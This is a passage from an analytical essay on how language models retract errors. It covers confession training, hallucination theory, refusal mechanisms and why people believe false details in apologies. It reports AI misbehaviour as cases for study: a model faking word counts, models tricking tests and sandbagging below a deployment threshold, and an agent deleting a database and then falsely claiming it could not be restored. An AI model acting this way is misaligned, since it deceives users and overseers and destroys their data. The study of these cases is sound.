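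This study counts a retraction whether or not a correct answer follows it. The grader, another language model, checks only for a statement that the answer doesn't fit the question, and it must not use its own knowledge to decide whether the answer was correct. One worked example in its instructions is a request for a football manager born in Sydney, with the sample reply "Guus Hiddink, born in Melbourne, Australia (near Sydney, Australia)." The grader is supposed to count this as a retraction because it mentions a birthplace other than Sydney. But Hiddink was born in the Netherlands, and Melbourne is about 700 kilometres from Sydney. The reply correctly indicates that Hiddink doesn't meet the request, so it scores as a success even though both of its claims about the world are false.

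That is a reasonable way to measure retraction, but it means the justified retractions in the table may contain false external claims, which nobody counted. The selection of questions doesn't rule them out either. It guarantees only that the model's separate replies contradict its answer, and a model that wrongly gives Melbourne as Hiddink's birthplace would meet that condition.

### The model's momentary belief

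Yang and Jia considered two explanations for why the models left most of their errors uncorrected even though they could answer the separate questions. A model might internally represent its answer as wrong without saying so, or it might represent the answer as right while writing it. To test this, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations. They trained it on 2,400 answers to general trivia questions, half correct and half false, that had nothing to do with retraction. They then applied the probe to the activations just after each answer about birthplaces or parents.

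The probe was poor at separating the models' correct answers from their wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers they would retract. Yang and Jia conclude that it measures a momentary belief, the model's internal assessment of its answer at that point, which can contradict what the model states when asked separately. General uncertainty doesn't explain the result. They tried three measures of uncertainty on Llama 3.1 8B, and all predicted retraction barely better than chance.

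This complicates the earlier test for lying, in which the tenant asks about the standard lease in a fresh conversation. A contradiction between the two conversations is weaker evidence of deceit than it looks, because Yang and Jia's models could get the birthplaces right when asked separately, yet their activations still resembled those for a correct answer when they gave the wrong one.

A correlation between the probe and retraction doesn't prove that one causes the other, so Yang and Jia also altered the belief directly. In the trivia data, they subtracted the average activation after false answers from the average after correct ones:

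$$v_l = h_l^{+} - h_l^{-}, \qquad h_l' = h_l \pm \alpha v_l.$$

Here $l$ is a layer of the network, $v_l$ is the direction from "incorrect" to "correct", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They applied the push only at the last token of the answer. Pushing towards "correct" almost eliminated retractions, while pushing towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones. With this second push, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 93% of its wrong answers on the birthplace questions, but only 52% of its retractions were justified, about the same share as if it had retracted answers at random. The internal signal therefore produces an admission whether or not the answer is wrong, so the admission is correct only when the signal correctly marks the answer as wrong.

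Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B stopped straight after its answer on 74% of the birthplace questions, which left it no chance to retract. Steering it towards "incorrect" cut this to 0.2%, and steering it the other way raised it to 99%. Adding the word "is" after the answer, which forced the model to continue, more than doubled its retractions of wrong answers to 57% without steering, though it made no difference on the parent questions. The wording of the request also matters, perhaps for the same reason. The model retracted 46% of its wrong answers when the request began "Can you name…" but only 6% when it said "Just name one".

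Steering also changed how later tokens used the answer. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, and value vectors determine what it contributes. Yang and Jia copied each of these from a steered model into an unsteered one. With "is" added, the copied value vectors raised Llama's retraction of wrong birthplace answers from 57% to 98%, while the copied weights raised it only to 59%. Steering seems to work mainly by changing how the model represents the person it has named.

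When a model does carry on, it tends to add external claims, such as the person's birthplace or profession, before the admission, and these can expose a conflict with the question. One of the steered replies rejects the poet Giannina Braschi as an answer about Panama City and explains, correctly, that she was born in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Another comes from Olmo 2, which Yang and Jia had steered too strongly while looking for a suitable strength. The model had named Sterling K. Brown as a television actor born in Johannesburg. It then wrote "Nope, that's incorrect" and offered Jonny Lee Miller, who is English and was born in Kingston upon Thames. Yang and Jia print this reply to illustrate unnatural phrasing, but it also shows a model, under artificial steering, making a false claim about the world two sentences after a correct admission.

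### Training a model to retract

Yang and Jia then trained the models to complete each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". After training, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 85% of its wrong birthplace answers, up from 26%, though the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. On the parent questions, both figures reached 90%. The original probe tracked the correctness of the answers more closely than before, and the original steering directions still controlled retraction. Yang and Jia infer that training made the model's momentary beliefs more accurate rather than only teaching it a phrase.

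The trained models saw the same types of question in training and in the test, so the gain may not extend to other types. The phrase "is not the correct answer" also contains no birthplace, replacement or explanation, which leaves no room for a false claim about the world. Training for such short admissions is a reasonable way to get correct ones without invented details, but a tenant who asks how much notice to give will want to know more than that the first answer was wrong.

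All of these results concern short factual answers, apart from one small experiment on arithmetic problems. Yang and Jia took 188 wrong solutions and pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards "incorrect" at the point of the first mistake. The model then reached the right final answer in 38% of them. Pushing it in the opposite direction also led to the right answer in 18%, so some of the gain came simply from disturbing the calculation. They left out reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps and often retract as they go, so the low retraction rates may not apply to many current assistants.

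### Confession training

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions, the separate compliance reports mentioned earlier. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model completes a task and gives its main answer.
2. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer and not from the user, asks for a report on that answer.
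3. The model lists every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each of them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate grader scores the report for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the assessment and the coverage of uncertainties. This score has no effect on the reward for the main answer.

A model that cheats on a task and admits it can thus keep the reward it got by cheating and get more for the admission. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used the confession procedure 25% of the time and ordinary task training the rest of the time.

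In one published example, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted. In its report, it marked the word-count instruction as not met and wrote that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

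Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it depends on how often the model misbehaves. A model that broke the rules in 4.4% of cases and never confessed would get the same figure.

The results for hallucination, meaning that the model states invented facts, are more informative because they separate the outcomes. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news article about the research, gives combined figures for five such tests:

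| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

(These add up to 95.3%, and the article doesn't explain the remainder.) The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, far above the retraction rates in Yang and Jia's study, although only the confession model was explicitly asked for a report. But in about 22% of its confessions, the model reported a hallucination it had not produced.

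A month later, in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared reports from before and after a newer version of the training. They sorted the reports by how each treated the specific misbehaviour its test looked for. When the model had not misbehaved, training made little difference, because the untrained model usually reported this correctly already. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to state plainly that it had failed an instruction, while the untrained model had often been unsure.

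The exception was a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures to confess in this test were borderline, because the model correctly admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the threshold.

It isn't clear whether these reports draw on anything beyond the transcript. Barak and colleagues note that a model writing a confession can access the internal activations from its original answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They don't know how much this helps, and suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. If the model did equally well on both, its confessions would probably rest on evidence in the context, as the admission by the tenant's assistant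 did.

### Why an admitted fault is easy to verify

The grader that scores confessions can be fooled like any other, so a model might learn to write dishonest reports that score well. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually pay better. Suppose a model has a hard programming task, with a 10% chance of writing code that really works and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking them earns more. In the report that follows, however, the model can simply show how it tricked the tests, which is easy to write and easy to check. If $p$ is the chance that the grader accepts a false denial and $q$ the chance that it verifies an honest admission, the model earns more by being honest whenever

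$$q > p.$$

Barak and colleagues expect $q$ to be high because a grader can check a single named fault more easily than search a whole answer for faults. They add that the worse and more deliberate the misbehaviour, the easier it should be for the model to provide convincing evidence of it.

OpenAI tested this with the word-count task, using a grader that was bad at counting to score both the letters and the reports. During training, the model learned to fool the grader with false counts in brackets, so the grader recognised fewer and fewer of the faulty letters. Yet the reports became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the word limits. When a report names a sentence and states that its count is wrong, even a grader that counts badly has a good chance of confirming the error.

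The argument applies only to reports that admit a fault. A report that claims full compliance is still about as hard to check as the original answer, which matters when the model hasn't noticed its mistake. OpenAI found that in nearly all missed confessions, the model was confused about the instructions or unaware that anything had gone wrong. Rewarding the model for honesty gives it no new information about what it got wrong.

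### What the reward could miss

Neither of OpenAI's posts reports testing whether confession training also discourages a false external claim attached to a true admission, so any answer has to be inferred from how the posts describe the reward.

Suppose an agent deletes a database and reports: "Objective: preserve the user's data. Result: not met. Why: I ran a destructive command, and the platform has no rollback function, so the data cannot be restored." The grader can confirm the true admission from the commands, but nothing in the transcript contradicts the false claim about rollback. OpenAI's grader has no ground-truth labels, meaning no definitive record of whether the model complied. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, it scores a report using the user's request, the answer and the confession. It could catch the false claim only if it already had information about the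 platform.

Let $c$ be the chance that the grader recognises the extra claim as false, $k$ the penalty if it does, and $g$ any credit the claim earns if it doesn't. Adding the claim then changes the expected reward by

$$\Delta R = (1-c)\,g - c\,k.$$

For a claim about the transcript, such as the number of words in a sentence, $c$ should be fairly high, so the reward discourages falsehoods. For a claim about an obscure platform or a withdrawn lease, $c$ may be close to zero. If such claims earn no credit, the reward barely encourages or discourages them, and the model would keep whatever tendency to invent details it already had. If they do earn credit, training could encourage them. They might earn credit because, as OpenAI writes, the model is rewarded for a structured explanation backed by evidence, and a specific detail about the platform might pass for evidence.

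The claim that honesty is the easiest course is also less convincing here. OpenAI argues that it is generally easier for a model to give a truthful account than to construct a false one that will convince the grader. That is plausible for the model's own conduct, because the evidence is in the context. But if the model has no information on whether the platform supports rollback, it can't give the true answer, while a plausible false one takes only a few words. It could instead state its uncertainty in the section of the report meant for that. The grader rewards coverage of uncertainties, which is probably the best protection in the scheme, but it would still have to detect when one was missing, and a confident sentence about rollback gives little sign of that.

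The comparison before and after training could not have detected the problem either. Barak and colleagues used a grader to sort each report by whether it acknowledged the misbehaviour and linked it to a failed instruction. The invented report about the database does both, so it would fall into the best of their five categories. They acknowledge a related limit, that a model may answer a report's questions honestly and still omit what nobody knew to ask about.

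The hallucination tests come closest to providing evidence on this question, because an accurate report there depends on facts outside the transcript. In the word-count experiment, where the text alone shows whether the model complied, the reports were also highly accurate when it had. In the hallucination tests, the model falsely confessed for about 21% of the answers that contained no hallucination. The tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But a false confession to inventing a date also implies that a correct date is unreliable.

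## Where the false detail comes from

The tenant's assistant needed only the conversation to admit its error, but the old standard lease and the year of its withdrawal came from outside it. Nobody seems to have traced how a detail like this arises during an apology. The account below therefore combines a mathematical theory of why models state falsehoods, some experiments on when they decline to answer, and two studies from 2026 on how models talk about themselves. Some parts of the account have much better support than others.

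### From the objection to the detail

When a company writes to a customer about a wrong bill, it usually explains what went wrong, how it happened, how it affects the customer and how the company will fix it. Models learn from many letters, incident reports and forum replies of this kind. When a user objects, the model's reply is therefore likely to include all of these parts, even ones the user didn't ask for, such as where the thirty-day figure came from in the tenant's case.

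The context supplies only some of the details in an admission of error. The tenant's conversation contained the mistake but not its origin. Similarly, an agent's log may show a deletion but not whether the data can be recovered. Replit's agent filled that gap with its claim about rollback.

At this point the assistant could stop, or write that it doesn't know why it said thirty. If it starts a sentence about the figure's origin instead, each word narrows what can come next. After "which the housing ministry withdrew in", hardly anything fits except a year. Suppose the model gives 2023 a probability of only 20% and spreads the rest over a dozen other years. It still has to print one of them, and a reader who sees "2023" can't tell that its probability was only 20%.

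The assistant can then build on the invented detail in later sentences. If the tenant asks whether the old lease still protects her, the assistant can describe transitional rules for a document that never existed.

### Why a missing fact becomes a false one

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model fresh from pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, can make false statements even if it learned only from true ones. The proof compares writing with the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones, and shows that a model that is bad at the easier task must also write falsehoods.

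Divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and suppose that the training text contains no errors. Mix training text with an equal amount of errors picked at random, and use the model to sort the mixture: if it gives a text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, call the text valid, and otherwise call it an error. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of the mixture that this rule sorts wrongly ("iiv" is short for "is it valid") and $\mathrm{err}$ the share of the model's own output that is false. Then

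$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because as long as it is large, simply rescaling some of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

The factor of 2 comes from averaging two error rates. Suppose the rule wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of the errors. The model gives each of these $f|E|$ errors a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up at least $f$ of its output. Suppose the rule also wrongly rejects a fraction $g$ of the training text. If $\delta$ is small, about $g$ of the model's output must also lie below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, since each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$,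 and the rest is false. The false output is therefore at least $f+g$, minus the corrections. The rule's error rate is $(f+g)/2$, because half of the mixture is errors and half is training text.

For a birthday, the correction $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, since there is one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The error rate therefore depends mainly on whether the training text lets the model tell the dates apart. A model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns it can learn, but birthdays follow no such patterns, so a model that never saw a particular one can't work it out.

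Kalai and colleagues turn this into a number using an idea from Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds that a birdwatcher has recorded belong to species she has seen exactly once, then roughly one in five of the next birds will be new to her. In the same way, the share of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many facts are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The precise version for arbitrary facts is

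$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta ,$$

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. Here $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With $s$ at 20%, 364 wrong dates and $\delta$ at zero, a hundred million examples give a minimum error rate of about 18%. A million examples give less than 8%, so "at least 20%" is a statement about very large collections of text.

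The theory also suggests why an invented detail resembles a true one. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, it named a work on boosting and online algorithms, finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. The university and general field were correct, but the title was made up and the year was off by one. The tenant's answer similarly mixes true and false information. The training text repeatedly describes governments issuing standard forms and later withdrawing them, but the ministry, form and year in a particular case are arbitrary facts that a model may have seen once or never.

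Her case is in one respect worse than a birthday, because everyone has a birthday. No national standard lease ever existed, so every specific answer to "which lease did the figure come from?" is false and the only valid reply is some form of "none" or "I don't know". (The general bound covers questions like this. The version with $s$ assumes that each question has one correct answer.)

The theory counts a whole response as a single error if it contains at least one falsehood. When applied to an apology like the one in the tenant's answer, it therefore can't predict which sentence will be false. It does imply that longer explanations are more likely to contain a falsehood. If an assistant adds five details that are each independently 90% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%.

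The bound also applies only to calibrated models, and later training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The theory therefore explains where the tendency to hallucinate starts, but not why developers haven't trained it away.

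### What the scoring rewards

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests. Most benchmarks (standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models) give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention, however wild it is. With a penalty of $L$ points for a wrong answer, guessing earns

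$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is positive only when $p > L/(1+L)$.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, which is a misprint, since its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, nine of which score answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer with some hallucination in it. WildBench is the closest of the ten to the tenant's situation, because a grader that rates a whole reply for helpfulness may well rate an apology higher if it includes a reason.

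*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, includes an example of this scoring. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but scored slightly lower than o4-mini on accuracy alone.

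In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues test how models respond when told the penalty for a mistake. They added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question, for instance that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a model that refused every question would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, even though its instructions were to answer only if it was more than 75% sure.

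That is good evidence that these models, which are only about a year old, guess too readily. It is weaker evidence that scoring made them that way. Showing that would require training the same model under two scoring systems and comparing the results, but the experiment used finished models with their default settings. It also used single questions with short answers. No leaderboard scores apologies, so the argument also assumes that a habit of guessing learned on exam questions carries over to explanations. This seems likely to me only because the same network writes both.

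### Whether a model answers or declines

Researchers have also looked inside models for the mechanism that determines whether a model produces an answer or "I don't know". Much of this work uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations down into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features respond to recognisable things, such as a topic or a tone.

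Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in a model's activations that track whether it recognises a person, film or other named thing. Pushing the activations along these directions could make a model refuse to answer questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't know when it would otherwise have refused. The researchers found the directions in the base model, before chat training, yet the same directions controlled refusals in the chat model. They infer that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

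Anthropic reported a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku the same year. According to a forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, that model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities suppress the refusal. If so, the model can invent an answer when it recognizes an entity well enough to suppress the refusal but lacks the particular fact. The post also describes a case of recognition without correct knowledge in Gemma 2 2B. Asked in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower, the model confidently predicted Dubai, and steering the recognition features still worked on this wrong answer.

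This could be happening with the tenant's lease. "Standard lease" and "housing ministry" are familiar phrases, and familiarity might be enough to suppress a refusal. But the experiments used direct questions about named entities, and nobody has looked for the same effect with vaguer phrases within an apology.

Not every model declines to answer by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied four models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, mostly the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly, got 402 wrong and declined 147. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, it gave 102 wrong answers and never declined. The model seems to have learned to decline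 when a question mentions a recent date rather than when it lacks the fact, and an apology about a lease would contain no such cue.

Kazei then read the model's activations just before it wrote the first word of its answer. A probe used them to predict whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer, and beat the best prediction from the question's text and category by 7.4 percentage points. The advantage was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was too small to distinguish from noise on these questions.

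To find out whether this signal causes refusals, Kazei pushed Qwen's activations along it once, at the end of the question, in groups of 30 questions:

| Without a push, the model | Strongest push towards declining | Strongest push towards answering |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer | All replies opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one | None opened like a refusal |
| Declined | All still declined | 77% became wrong answers |
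| Gave a correct answer | 53% still correct | 93% still correct |

When the push stopped the model from saying "I don't know", the model mostly made up false answers, so there was little hidden knowledge behind the refusals. This is some evidence, at least in this small model, against the idea that an assistant invents a cause although it "really" knows better.

Kazei also searched 32,768 features for one that marks a confabulation and found none. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected the question's topic and phrasing. Kazei concludes that Qwen confabulates when its normal answering process runs without the fact, and that declining is the special state, the reverse of how Claude 3.5 Haiku works. But the search covered one set of features at one layer, and those features accounted for only half of the variation in the activations, so a marker could exist elsewhere.

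Training probably sets the default. Llama declined 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with about 37% for Qwen. Llama's developers included a training stage that taught it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. Size isn't the obvious explanation, because more than doubling the size of the Qwen model did little to close a related gap in how well its activations predicted correct answers. Still, the two families differ in many other ways, and all of these models are much smaller than the assistants most people use.

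An apologetic tone also doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer. One feature that Kazei examined, associated with words like "sorry" and "oops", was active in 97% of Qwen's refusals. Yet the refusals didn't contain those words, and manipulating the feature never made the model open with an apology, so the feature correlates with refusing but seems to have no effect on the opening. The tenant's assistant, by contrast, apologised explicitly and then went on to answer.

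### After the first false sentence

A model that commits itself early to a wrong answer may then make further false statements to support it, including some that it would recognise as false if asked about them separately. Kalai and colleagues list this effect, called "snowballing", among the proposed causes of hallucination, and credit the term to a 2023 paper by Zhang and others. The models of 2023 are obsolete, but they gave the conclusion before the reasons, as the tenant's assistant did.

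Later results suggest that an early commitment strongly influences the rest of a reply but doesn't determine it. When Kazei forced Qwen to begin with the opening of a refusal, without changing its activations, about a third of the replies ended as refusals. The same thing happened when pushing on the activations produced the opening. In the remaining cases, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then asserted a false answer.

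The opening of an apology does little to determine what the model says next. After "You're right, I told you thirty days," it can honestly say "I don't know why" or give an explanation involving an invented ministry. In Kazei's experiments, the model chooses between answering and declining at the first word, where researchers can find the choice. In self-criticism, it admits the error first and makes the equivalent choice somewhere in the third or fourth sentence, where nobody has looked for it.

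Reasoning before answering helps with some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. Spelling out the word works because the question contains the letters to be counted. Reasoning can't recover the origin of the thirty-day figure if it isn't in the context or the model's memory, and a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to invent one.

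A false detail may influence a conversation for longer if it comes up more often. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, measured how long different kinds of content affect a model's later behaviour. The effect of a single assertion faded by about 80% with each turn. Facts about the user established over several turns kept much more of their effect after a stretch of neutral conversation. If false details work the same way, a standard lease that the assistant mentions once may soon stop affecting its answers, while one that the tenant asks about three times could keep affecting them. But Chen didn't study false details in apologies, and the paper is mainly about how much a chatbot encourages users to depend on it.

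### Conversations that call for a story

The same paper contains the clearest evidence that the form of a conversation can lead a model to make things up. Chen gave a reasoning model (the paper doesn't name it) messages in which a user described a real experience and invited the model to respond in kind. In about 40% of its turns, the model made up a personal past. It claimed to have had pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup.

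Chen's first attempt had found almost none of this, because it used messages in which a user relied increasingly on the model for support, and those didn't prompt the model to talk about itself. When the messages called for a personal story, the model made one up. Part of the effect came from the role it had been given, since the rate of invented childhoods fell to 22% under a plain assistant prompt, but that is still high.

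An instruction not to claim a personal past reduced the rate of invented autobiography from 39% to 1%. An unrelated rule, added as a placebo, did not remove the behaviour, so the effect came from the instruction's content. That is encouraging, but invented autobiography is unusually easy to prevent. A language model has no childhood, so any claim it makes about having one is false, and it only has to avoid the whole category. A rule against false claims about the world is much harder to follow. If the tenant's assistant can't distinguish its true claim about clause 14 from its false one about the standard lease, it has to drop both or keep both.

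Lee's study of handwritten exam answers, described earlier, asked for explanations directly. The 603 replies differed a great deal between models:

| Model | Accuracy without framing | Explanations that mention stereotyping | Explanations that begin with thanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 18 of 96 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 10 of 52 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 16 of 114 | 0 |
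| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 5 of 113 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 2 of 114 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 68 of 114 | 108 |

DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and named its own stereotyping far more often than any other model. A model that makes more errors has more to explain, but GPT-4o did almost as badly, tended to make the same mistake about the teenager's answer, and almost never mentioned stereotypes. If the explanations reported what had gone wrong inside each model, two models with such similar errors would probably give more similar accounts. Lee suggests reading these explanations as a genre of plausible text, which fits the fact that nearly every one of DeepSeek's began by thanking the user.

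The sessions were separate, so DeepSeek could not have used or ignored its diagnosis. The result shows only that a model with poor judgement can produce a fluent diagnosis.

Lee also counted explanations that blamed something outside the model, for example by calling the text misleading, and found only 4 in 603, three of them from DeepSeek. This is weak evidence that models rarely invent outside causes for their errors, because the task offered very little to blame. It involved just three short texts about happiness, with no server, ministry or documentation. A word search would also miss a false claim in a sentence that accepts full responsibility, which is how the tenant's assistant presented the standard lease.

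Lee discloses that the AI tools used for coding and analysis fabricated a summary of a code review and made up a quotation as supporting evidence. These fabrications are closer to invented external claims, but they were ordinary working errors, not part of an apology. Lee caught them by checking manually, and they didn't affect the results.

### An experiment on self-criticism

Neither study tests whether models make false claims about the world while admitting real errors. Lee's models explained real errors, but nobody checked what they said about the world. Chen's model had made no error, and the facts it invented were about itself. Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent tasks in a simulated computer system where it sometimes deletes the wrong files. They would keep the runs where the log shows that it deleted the wrong files, then ask it about the deletion.

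In each run, a coin flip would decide whether the system keeps backups, and the agent would have no way to find out the result. If it still made a definite claim about backups, it would be wrong about half the time, whichever claim it made. Doubling the number of false claims would then estimate how many claims had no basis, including the ones that happened to be true.

The researchers could vary the conditions one at a time:

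| Change | What a difference in false claims would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ask only what happened, or also ask why and whether the files can be restored | The request draws out the detail |
| Add the system's documentation to the context | The detail fills a gap in the evidence |
| Present the same log as another agent's work | Self-criticism has an effect beyond ordinary confabulation |
| Tell the agent to state when it doesn't know, with an unrelated rule as a placebo | An instruction can help, as it did with invented pasts |

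The main result would be the share of correct admissions that come with at least one false external claim. A standard test would need about 700 correct admissions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15%. This is feasible when the whole system is simulated and the researchers know every fact about it.

The most important of these comparisons is presenting the log as another agent's work. If the agent invents as much about another agent's mistakes as about its own, the apology doesn't contribute to the falsehood, and ordinary hallucination is enough to explain it. If it invents more about its own mistakes, the explanation also has to involve self-criticism, perhaps the habit of giving reasons along with an apology.

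The system's name could also matter. An agent might admit that it lacks information about an unfamiliar platform but make confident claims about a famous one, even though it can't see the user's backup settings on either. The researchers could test this by running the same simulation with a familiar name and an invented one. If recognizing a name suppresses refusals in apologies as it does in short answers, the familiar name should produce more false claims.

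## Why readers and automated graders accept the false part

A false detail in an apology does little harm if the reader doubts it, but experiments in psychology suggest that people tend to believe the kind of reply the tenant got, a frank admission followed by a tidy explanation with a date in it. She has good reason to doubt the explanation, because the assistant has just got a simple question about her lease wrong. The participants in the experiments judged witnesses, politicians and short written descriptions, so the results may not apply to chatbots. Automated graders, by contrast, often lack access to the facts that would show a claim to be false.

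### Admitting a fault

Trial lawyers sometimes "steal thunder" by revealing damaging facts about their own client before the other side can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested the tactic on students in two simulated trials. In an assault trial, 257 students either never learned of damaging evidence about the defendant, learned of it from the prosecutor, or heard it from the defence lawyer before the prosecutor repeated it. In a negligence trial, 148 students heard damaging evidence about a key witness from the opposing lawyer, from the witness himself, or not at all. In both trials, the evidence did significantly less damage when the person's own side revealed it. The analysis suggested that disclosure made that side more credible, which in turn affected the verdicts. Dolnik, Case and Williams, in *Stealing thunder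 as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that the tactic works even if the lawyer doesn't try to play the evidence down.

Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, looked at what people gain by explaining a confession. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician who opposed corruption but whose team had accepted a donation from a prohibited source. They then rated him on scales from 1 to 9:

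| What the students read | Trustworthiness | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| An oversight committee revealed the donation | 3.76 | 4.66 |
| The politician revealed it himself | 4.75 | 5.40 |
| He also explained why he was confessing | 5.63 | 6.24 |
| He also described how his team had found the problem | 5.73 | 6.08 |

Across this and five similar experiments, with 1,573 participants in total, confessing raised both ratings. The added explanations raised trustworthiness further but made no clear difference to expertise. The students had only the politician's word that his team had investigated extensively, much as the tenant has only the assistant's word that it gave the most common figure instead of reading the clause.

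The tenant needs to know whether the assistant is well informed about housing law, and she can learn little about that from its candour, because an honest assistant can still be ignorant. Yet the politician's confession raised ratings of both his trustworthiness and his expertise, which suggests that people don't judge the two separately.

The tenant's situation differs somewhat from these experiments. The lawyers and the politician disclosed the problem before anyone else raised it. Her assistant admitted its error only after she objected, and the Replit agent did so only after Lemkin asked it directly. The results apply more closely to unprompted retractions and to reports from models with confession training. The effect may also depend on attention. In one mock-jury experiment, stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts only when jurors had little chance to think about the case. That would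 make the effect a bigger risk for someone who skims a long apology than for someone who reads it carefully.

### Claims that make the speaker look worse

People who suspect a lie usually look for a motive. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that people seem unbiased when they report something against their own interest, so readers would be less likely to suspect some false claims. For example, a reader might reasonably conclude that the Replit agent had no reason to falsely claim that it had destroyed every version of the database.

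The lack of a motive is evidence against a lie, but not against a mistake. A reader who sees no reason for the model to lie may not ask how it could know whether its claim is true. The Replit agent, for example, had no access to the documentation on rollback.

An unflattering admission may also be weaker evidence when it comes from a model. An employee who admits to destroying a database could lose her job, so she is unlikely to say so unless it is true. A model has no job to lose, and its training may have rewarded it for taking the blame, so it could readily make an unflattering claim even when the claim is false.

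The claim about the old standard lease is slightly different because it implies that thirty days used to be right, which excuses the assistant a little. On its own, it might have made the tenant suspicious. But it comes after the assistant has accepted the blame, so it looks more like background information than a defence.

### How much an admission should count

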